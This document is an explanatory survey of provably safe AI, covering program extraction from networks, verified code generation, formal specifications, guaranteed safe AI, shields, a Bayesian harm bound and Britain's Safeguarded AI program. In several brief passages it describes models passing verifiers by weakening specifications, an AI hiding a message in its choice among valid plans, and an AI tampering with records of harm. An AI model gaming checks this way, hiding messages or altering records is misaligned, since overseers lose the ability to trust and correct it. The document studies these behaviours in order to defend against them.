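Neural networks have the breadth that formal systems lack, and they can already write code and proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2025), a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, therefore proposed using them to write the formal knowledge. Developers would not deploy their most powerful networks. Those networks would learn how to do what people want, then export that knowledge as software with a proof that it works, and people would deploy only the software. Tegmark argued that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it down, and then check it, rather than put him on board to steer.

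This would remove the bottleneck that held back expert systems and Cyc, because nobody would have to write the knowledge by hand.

### Extracting an algorithm from a trained network

The most literal way to export what a network has learned is to take the network apart. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a program called MIPS that does this for small networks and produces Python code without human help. Tegmark, one of the researchers, likes to illustrate it with the addition of binary numbers. The network reads one digit from each number at a time, starting with the ones. At each step it updates a list of numbers h, its hidden state, and outputs a digit y:

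hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where xᵢ is the current pair of digits, and f and g are small neural networks. MIPS then works as follows:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS switches to a simpler set and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
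3. It groups the hidden states into clusters. For addition, 10,000 hidden states form four tight clusters, which suggests that they stand for the four combinations of two binary digits.
4. It tries all 4! = 24 ways to match clusters with combinations. For each, it tabulates how the two digits change with the input and looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. It keeps the shortest program.

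Slightly tidied, the result for addition is

```
b = 0
for each pair of digits c, d:
    a = 1 if an odd number of b, c, d are 1, otherwise 0
    b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
    output a
```

Anyone who has learned to add on paper can recognize b as the carried digit. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) and outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 in binary with the ones digit first. Tegmark describes the last step in an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*. The researchers rewrote the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and manually wrote a proof that it adds all binary numbers correctly, including those the network was not trained on.

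MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess the program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, a network could do the task but MIPS couldn't extract a working program from it. Some networks had stored a continuous quantity, for example to track the most common digit so far, and such quantities don't form clusters.

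A successful extraction can also be unreadable. One network learned to add up the last five numbers it had seen. When MIPS skipped the simplification in step 2, it produced a program with five variables, whose starting values included 198 and 483, and formulas such as a + b − e − 187. With the simplification, the five variables hold the last five numbers. Both programs have an exact semantics, but only the second makes clear what it computes.

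These networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and Michaud and colleagues call their method a modest first attempt. Their results are good evidence that automatic extraction is possible, but only weakly suggest that it would work on a language model.

### Writing code with a machine-checked proof

A language model can also write a new program for a task, whatever method it would use to do the task itself. Tegmark uses the term *vericoding* for a process in which a person writes a formal specification, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a simple checker confirms the proof, as in the proof assistants that mathematicians use. In "vibe coding", by contrast, people describe what they want in English and hope that the code is right. Tegmark says the proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

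Suppose the program has to find the largest number in a list. The specification has a *precondition*, that the list isn't empty, and a *postcondition*, that the result is in the list and nothing in the list is larger. The model might write a loop that reads the numbers in order and remembers the largest so far. To prove the loop correct, the model also has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true at every step. In this case, the invariant is that the remembered number is the largest of those already read. This is true after the first number, each step keeps it true, and when the loop ends it implies the postcondition. An automatic solver fills in most of the remaining proof in Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. In Lean, the author has to supply more of the steps.

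In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in these three languages, about half of them new, and tested nine models. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
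| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark gave the figures in the last column without mentioning that they combine nine models. He also said that success at an easier task, proving that existing Dafny code is correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was for a single model, but the 96% again combined all the models; the best single model reached 89%.

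Newer results are much higher on some of the same tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out groups with less reliable specifications. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these in the original study. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the same conditions, with its reasoning mode off. When it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search a library of theorems, it solved 60.3% within ten model calls and 95.0% within fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from the changed setup, and the original figures were far below what such models could do.

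Other tests are harder. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses 77 classical algorithms, on which Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 40.3% of the time in Dafny but only 7.8% in Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites results for GPT-5.5 on programming contest problems. The model wrote correct Rust code for 92% of them, but it succeeded only 14% of the time when given correct code and a correct specification and asked to prove that they matched.

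At the other extreme, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 96 of 100 Lean proofs taken from software projects, and all 100 with additional tools. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated all of CompCert, a verified compiler, into Lean in six weeks. CompCert turns C code into machine code and comes with a proof that it preserves the program's behavior. The agents could copy from the finished compiler and proof, which made the task easier than writing them from scratch, but it was still far larger than the single functions in most benchmarks.

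### Writing world models as programs

The weak form of the proposal needs a world model that people can inspect, and language models can also write one. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented an agent called WorldCoder in 2024. It learns about its environment by writing a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action.

One of its tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent records what happens after each move. If the program mispredicts any recorded move, the language model receives the mismatch and revises the program. For example, a first draft might let the player push two boxes at once. The agent tries it, the boxes don't move, and the model adds the condition that a box can move only if the square beyond it is empty.

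An agent that has never earned a reward could explain everything it has seen with a program that never gives rewards, and would then have no reason to try anything. WorldCoder therefore requires the program to fit the record and also to predict that some plan will earn a reward. The agent carries out this plan, and either earns the reward or learns something the program got wrong.

WorldCoder learned to solve Sokoban levels with two boxes after fewer than 100 moves, while standard deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million. This comparison favors WorldCoder, because its language model's training text presumably covered Sokoban, while the reinforcement learners started with no knowledge of the game. However, WorldCoder also adapted to a version with teleport gates, which the training text is less likely to have covered.

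A single program becomes hard to revise as the environment gets more complicated. PoE-World, which Ellis and other colleagues presented in 2025, instead combines many short programs, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces off a paddle. The probability of the next state s′, given the state s and the action a, is

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ p₁(s′ | s, a)^θ₁ × p₂(s′ | s, a)^θ₂ × …,

where pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is a weight learned from observations. The system learned usable models of the video games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. As in Markov logic, a reader can't tell what one weight implies without looking at the rest of the model.

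Both systems received the game's objects ready-made, so they didn't have to work out from pixels what counts as a box or a ball. Their success therefore doesn't show that language models can solve the grounding problem. Observations also can't fully confirm a program, since two programs may both match every recorded move but predict different results for the next one. But an auditor can read the condition about the square behind the box and ask what happens if that square is a hole, which she couldn't do with a neural world model.

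### Translating and proving mathematics

*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Mathematics is the easiest place to try it, because mathematicians already write precisely and Lean has a large library of definitions. Machines have also become very good at proving the formalized statements. In August 2025, as Bursuc and colleagues report, a system called Seed-Prover proved more than half of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, and 78.1% of past olympiad problems that people had formalized. Together with a geometry program, it solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. By October 2026, when OpenAI released its model's manuscripts, machines were writing proofs for research as well as for competition problems.

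Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. For instance, the claim "some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n" is false in ordinary arithmetic. But in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and Lean accepts a proof of the word-for-word translation with n = 0.

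### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The same problem affects software. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that has to sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

An empty list has no two positions to compare, so a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier would accept the proof.

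The obvious repairs can fail too. These are wrong outputs that still pass when the input is [3, 1, 3]:

| Specification | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| in order | [ ] |
| in order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| in order, same values as the input | [1, 3] |
| in order, same length and same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| in order, each value as often as in the input | none |

Only the last specification requires the program to return [1, 3, 3]. Programmers would probably notice the mistake here because sorting is a familiar task. They are less likely to notice a similar mistake in a specification of safe driving. People often misread even short specifications.

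*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes when translating 581 programming contest problems from English into formal specifications. A faithful specification has to accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, so the researchers turned the specifications into programs and ran them on test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models passed on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models on 21.5% to 25.5%.

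Even the best model therefore failed on more than one problem in five. If a system needed ten such specifications and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were faithful would be 0.778¹⁰, or about 8%. Specifications that accept wrong answers are more dangerous than those that reject correct ones, which only stop people from using a good program. Agarwal and colleagues also found that pass rates dropped as they added more tests, so the true rate of unfaithful specifications may be higher.

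Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems when they examined a small sample of successful vericoding results by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another language.

People make these mistakes as well. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 reference specifications written by people. The audit found errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's creators agreed with every finding. In 15 cases, somebody had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In a specification for finding the largest number in a list, this mistake would turn "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number" into "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can meet the second version when the list is empty. Another 13 descriptions had more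 than one reasonable reading, so even a perfect translator might not produce the version the author meant.

The proofs exposed only about half of these errors. For 34 of the flawed specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. Claude's own specifications looked much better. In one run, it wrote valid ones for 157 of the 161 tasks. But the agents themselves judged validity, with some checking by the researchers, and the tasks were easier than contest problems, so this result is less reliable than the 77.8% from *Verus-SpecGym*.

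A model may also pass the verifier by weakening the specification itself. In an example from *LiveFMBench* (2026), a program had to guarantee that every number in an array is zero, and the model changed the guarantee to allow ones too. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes an audit of a system that produces verified code. Some components had guarantees that didn't mention anything defined in the specification. When *AlgoVeri* added a check for such tricks, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny dropped by about 15%. Bursuc and colleagues prevented some of these tricks by not letting models edit the specification and by rejecting commands such as "assume(false)", which lets a verifier prove anything.

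Locking the specification helps only if it was right to begin with. A simple check is to ask another model whether the formal specification matches the English request, but Agarwal and colleagues found that such a judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. Amster and colleagues suspected that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward reading the specification as one for sorting. In their tool, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the two English texts. In one example, the function was supposed to remove the first item of a list. The first model translated the specification as keeping everything except the last item, and the second model detected the difference.

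Averaged over faithful and unfaithful specifications, the tool classified 88% to 93% correctly, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both versions. Most of the errors in this test were planted deliberately, so natural errors might be easier or harder to find. The improvement also nearly vanished with the strongest judge, in a version of the tool that let the judge see the specification too.

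### Does the extractable share grow with intelligence?

Tegmark's proposal is most useful if networks can turn most of what they know into programs. He conjectures that the share they can convert grows with their intelligence. He pointed out that cats can't write code at all, while people can convert a modest fraction of their knowledge. If the trend continued, the most powerful AI systems would also be the easiest to replace with verified software.

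The conjecture can be tested only if it is restricted to programs that people can read or prove something useful about. Without that restriction, copying a network's weights into an unreadable program would already export 100% of its learned knowledge.

Rising scores on vericoding and Lean proofs show that stronger models can export more knowledge, but not that they can export a larger share of what they have learned. Suppose one network has learned 100 things and can export 10 of them, and its successor has learned 600 and can export 30. The number of things exported has tripled, but the share has dropped from 10% to 5%.

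A better test would start with tasks that several networks can already do, and have each network write a program for every task. If the conjecture is right, the gap between a network's own score and its program's score should shrink as networks improve, on tasks such as recognizing pedestrians or judging an argument as well as on sorting. Tegmark did not present such a comparison in his talk.

Some existing results are evidence against the conjecture. Agarwal and colleagues found that models often couldn't write a faithful specification for a problem even when they could write correct code for it. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), more capable models write more specifications that are formally valid, but the faithfulness of the specifications doesn't improve in proportion. This evidence is limited, because that study compared only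 three models and both results concern specifications, which are only one kind of knowledge. GPT-5.4's jump to 95% also suggests that early failures may not be permanent.

Networks may also have little access to their own methods, like the language model that incorrectly described how it had added two numbers. That model can still write a correct addition program, because its training text explains arithmetic. The problem is more serious for skills that nobody has described well. No one has written a short program that recognizes pedestrians, and a network that recognizes them may be unable to write one either, especially if Sutton is right about the complexity of minds.

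Tegmark made a more promising argument in the earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He predicted that most of a large language model's parameters would store facts instead of algorithms. Developers could then move the facts into a database and verify the much smaller part that remained. Like copying from existing records, this would work better for birth dates than for common sense. Proving the algorithms correct also would not show that the facts in the database are true.

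Tegmark's proposal could still succeed for many tools even if the share never grows. People can specify what a compiler or an encryption program should do, and his group is working with others to verify the messaging app Signal. But where people can't write a specification, a model can't prove that its program meets one. Companies that want abilities that people can't specify would still have a reason to deploy the neural network itself.

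## What can be proved about an AI built this way?

If nobody can replace a neural network with verified software, a company that deploys the network can still try to prove something about its actions. In the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the network proposes an action, and a verifier allows the action only if it meets a specification according to a world model. Proofs about Russell's well-founded AI, in which every part has a defined meaning, would need the same kind of world model and specification.

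### The form of the claim

The resulting guarantee has the form

P_M(violation) ≤ δ, for every world model M in a set W.

Here P_M(violation) is the probability, according to M, that the AI violates the specification. The limit δ is zero if the verifier proves that a violation is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation.

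The guarantee covers a set of models because designers often know what could happen without knowing how likely it is. Using a set is especially useful for modeling people, since an accurate and readable model of human behavior may be impossible to write. Designers can instead list what a person might do and have the verifier check every possibility.

Suppose the care robot fills a bath, shuts off the water and unlocks the bathroom door. Nobody can predict when the patient will get in, so the model allows any moment in the next ten minutes. The water cools by at most 0.2 degrees a minute, and the thermometer is never off by more than half a degree. If the robot unlocks the door only when the reading is between 40.5 and 42.5, the true temperature starts between 40 and 43 and falls by at most 2 degrees, so it is between 38 and 43 whenever she gets in.

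This proof needs a complete list of the relevant things the patient might do, but no theory of her habits. If she might turn on the hot tap, no reading is safe enough, so the designers have to lock the tap. A model that allows everything that can happen, and probably some things that can't, is called a *sound overapproximation*. Using one makes the robot refuse some baths that would have been safe, such as one at 39 degrees that the patient would have got into at once.

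Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the grades:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained black-box simulator | causal models that experts have fully audited | models proved to be sound abstractions of physics |
| Specification | English rules that a black-box AI interprets | formal rules that use neural networks to recognize some concepts | handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
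| Verifier | a standard set of tests | automated tests that would eventually cover every input | a proven limit on the probability of failure |

A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. If the world model is a black-box simulator, for example, even a perfect proof is only about the simulator.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

The network that proposes a plan can also write the proof, even if nobody trusts the network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain that this works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a program short enough for people to inspect can check one mechanically.

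Factoring is similar. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 work by multiplying them. The same check catches a wrong answer, however skilled or dishonest its source is.

In Russell's secure digital ecosystem, computers run only programs that come with proofs of their safety. This relies on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this approach to drones, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI, none of which would operate without a valid proof.

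People no longer have to trust the proof's author, but they still have to trust the checker, the hardware, the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A dishonest AI can also exploit its choice among valid answers. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, it can hide a ten-bit message in which plan it picks, or pick the one that does the most harm of a kind the specification doesn't cover. One proposed defense is to require a proof that the answer is unique, so the AI can only give that answer or refuse. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so the designers would have to add a rule for choosing one, such as picking the cheapest plan and breaking ties alphabetically.

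### How model error limits a guarantee

Even a small error in the world model can greatly weaken what a strong proof guarantees about the real world. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, a robot fails with probability at most one in a million over 1,000 steps. Suppose also that at each step, the model's probabilities for what happens next may be off by up to ε = 0.0001 in *total variation*, which means that the model's probability for any event at that step is within 0.0001 of the true probability.

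We can imagine the model and the real world running side by side. If they have agreed so far, we can match them up so that they also agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore agree for all 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The proof doesn't cover the other cases, so we have to assume that the robot fails in all of them:

true failure probability ≤ 0.000001 + (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.095.

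The guarantee has weakened from one in a million to about one in ten. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general formula (1 − ε)ⁿ as a simple way to include doubts about the model in a guarantee.

A better proof would hardly help here, because almost all of the 0.095 comes from the model. To reduce the model's share to one in a million, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Even if every error were easy to spot, testers would need about three billion steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is that low. Because the world model itself needs testing, proof is still subject to the limits of testing that it was supposed to make up for.

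The real failure rate may be much lower than 0.095, because many errors in the model would be harmless. Engineers can also design the robot to recover from surprises, where the world departs from the model. Suppose a backup controller can handle any single surprise, so that the robot fails only after two in a row. There are 999 pairs of consecutive steps, and the probability of two surprises in each pair is at most ε², so the model's share of the limit falls to about one in 100,000. But this assumes that the probability of a surprise is still at most ε right after another surprise, when whatever caused the first may cause a second.

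Supporters of the framework also suggest verifying only a short period at a time. With ten steps between checks, the limit for each period is about 0.001, but over a hundred periods the limits add up to about 0.1 again. Short periods help only if the checks detect errors in the model before those errors cause harm.

### Shields that reweight actions

If designers can't prove that a whole plan is safe, they can filter the AI's actions one at a time. Such a filter is called a *shield*. Most shields block any action that breaks a logical rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead make each action more or less likely according to how safe it is:

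new probability of a = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe).

Here π(a) is the probability that the network would have chosen action a. A probabilistic logic program computes P(safe | a), and P(safe) is the average of these values, weighted by π.

In their example, a network would accelerate a car with probability 0.5. A detector gives a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule in the program gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Assuming for simplicity that every other action is always safe, P(safe) is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which raises the probability of a safe action from 0.64 to 0.84.

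Yang and colleagues prove that their shield never lowers the probability of a safe action, as measured by its own safety model. But the car in the example still accelerates more than one time in five. A shield that blocks actions would prevent this, but it must classify every action as safe or unsafe, so it has to round the sensor readings. If the sensors give a 0.6 probability of fire ahead and 0.4 to the right, that shield treats the fire ahead as certain and the way to the right as clear.

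They tested the method in three simple games: collecting stars near fires, a version of Pac-Man, and car racing. With noisy sensors, their agents broke the safety rules 51.3% less often during training than agents without a shield, and 24.5% less often than agents with a blocking shield. They also earned slightly higher scores. The agents without a shield had no safety sensors, so part of the 51.3% reduction may come from the extra information those sensors provide.

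In car racing, the blocking shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's momentum, so an action could pass the check and still take the car off the track.

A shield can avoid more danger by looking further ahead, but the cost rises quickly. These are the results for Pac-Man, where fewer violations give a lower score:

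| Steps ahead | Size of the compiled program | Seconds to evaluate | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

### A limit on harm from many theories

Shields rely on a single safety model, which may be wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from many theories of the world, without knowing which one is true. If the theories' estimates of danger are combined, the wrong theories may outweigh the true one. Using the highest estimate instead never underestimates the danger, but it may rule out every action.

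The compromise is to consider only theories that are still plausible. The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it with every observation. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories becomes the limit.

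Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior of 0.25, and these are the probabilities after some observations:

| Theory | Probability now | Estimate of harm | Kept if α = 0.05? | Kept if α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | no | yes |

The average estimate, weighted by probability, is about 0.04. The limit is 0.2 if α is 0.05 and 0.9 if α is 0.01.

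Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is never removed. In this example, we can be about 80% confident of that in the limit if α is 0.05, and about 96% if α is 0.01.

The proof relies on the true theory having produced the observations. Those observations may make the theory look improbable for a while, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's probability. If the chance of the price reaching 1/δ times its starting value were greater than δ, an investor who bought at the start and sold at that point would profit on average, which is impossible because the price does not rise on average.

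The result allows the world to change as the AI acts, but it has other demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on the list from the start, with a prior above zero. The list must be short, or the system may become extremely cautious. With a million equally likely theories and a target of 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million, so a theory with almost no support can block an action. The system also needs accurate probabilities for all the theories, which computers usually can't calculate for rich models.

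The theories may also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody *records* harm. As long as the records are correct, no observation can distinguish them. If an AI tampers with the records, the new data will support the second theory. A small α keeps both theories on the committee until then, so the AI can avoid even the first act of tampering, but only if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

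Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules. A reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused explosions but earned little. With α near 1, it caused them often. With values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged the theories' estimates. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious limit in practice, although averaging offers no comparable guarantee.

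A limit on the risk of each action also allows the total risk to grow with the number of actions. If each action can carry a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions can reach 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

### Can anyone model people and biology?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for the systems that matter most. The bath proof works because the patient can do only a few relevant things. But a chatbot can change what people believe and want, and nobody can list every effect a sentence might have on every reader. In biology, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require a proof of safety, but critics think predicting a virus's danger would mean simulating a human body molecule by molecule.

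Specifications can also leave out hazards. The bath proof covers scalding, but it would still be valid if the patient drowned in water at 40 degrees.

The critics also object that advocates use closed, well-understood domains such as aircraft control to show that guarantees are feasible, but use powerful general-purpose AI to show that guarantees are important. Success with an autopilot is weak evidence that the same method will work for a chatbot.

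Supporters argued in a detailed 2025 reply that a world model can be a sound overapproximation, which covers everything that could happen without predicting exactly what will. For instance, a program could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies. Another suggestion is to limit synthesizers to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

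These rules are easier to check than "harmless", but they guarantee less. A virus that destroys wheat might pass the protein test, and the approved list only ensures that the machine obeys the board.

The supporters also conceded that the framework is unsuited to chatbots. They recommended it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, and hoped to cover more of the economy by building many narrow systems. Critics then asked how much valuable work such systems could do, and how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. In their reply, the supporters gave no specific answer to the second question, which is central to the danger from very capable AI.

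Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then world models accurate enough for verification must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI could cause harm using a model of one route that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm.

Supporters make a stronger argument when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model makes them explicit. They also want monitors that compare the world model with what actually happens and switch to a backup system if the two differ. This makes sense because the guarantee holds only if the model is right. One critic replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but this is better taken as an objection to the name, since few people would take "guaranteed safe" to mean "safe if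 our model is right".

### Technical obstacles

Verifying an AI would be hard even with a good world model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues summarize 15 principles for verifying AI. Sanjit Seshia, one of their co-authors, published these principles with others in 2022. One obstacle is that neural networks are hard to analyze directly, so engineers need simpler descriptions of them that support valid proofs.

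Another difficulty is that some parts of an AI have no formal specification, such as the network that recognizes pedestrians for a self-driving car, so engineers can't simply verify the system part by part. Seshia and his co-authors suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car, such as how far it stays from other objects, and having a program work out what this requires of each part. They also recommend building verification into training and continuing to check the system while it runs.

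### What had been built by late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the framework. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million research program, which Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to develop a "gatekeeper" that would let people use powerful AI safely in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

Much of that plan has changed. ARIA had intended to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, but it stopped the selection in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later canceled a second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that this was mistaken.

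Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and her revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to software tools for writing models and proofs. She considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. She notes that as machines take over the search for proofs, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the program is also developing ways to help people audit them.

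ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now focuses on cybersecurity. It invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will attack the results. At the time of writing, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first call for such projects.

This differs from proving that an AI's actions are safe. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple proposed as a demonstration, could protect a power grid from an AI's attacks without proving anything about the AI. This goal is also more realistic, because engineers can specify a firewall's behavior much more precisely than they can specify harmlessness, and language models are getting better at writing verified code.

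One of ARIA's earlier projects is closer to the original plan. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. The team is working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA's description gives no measured results and no limit on the probability of failure.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Four of the seven researchers who worked on the limit on harm are affiliated with it. Their experiment is only a numerical demonstration in a small artificial game. They list six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to define harm in ordinary language, and how to stop an AI from exploiting errors in the system that estimates the risk.

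*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that another funder, the American military's research agency DARPA, invited proposals in February for systems that closely combine machine learning with automated reasoning.

Dalrymple himself told The Guardian that full guarantees might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* quotes more of the interview, in which he blamed economic pressure and said that the next best thing people could do, and might manage in time, was to control and reduce the harm.
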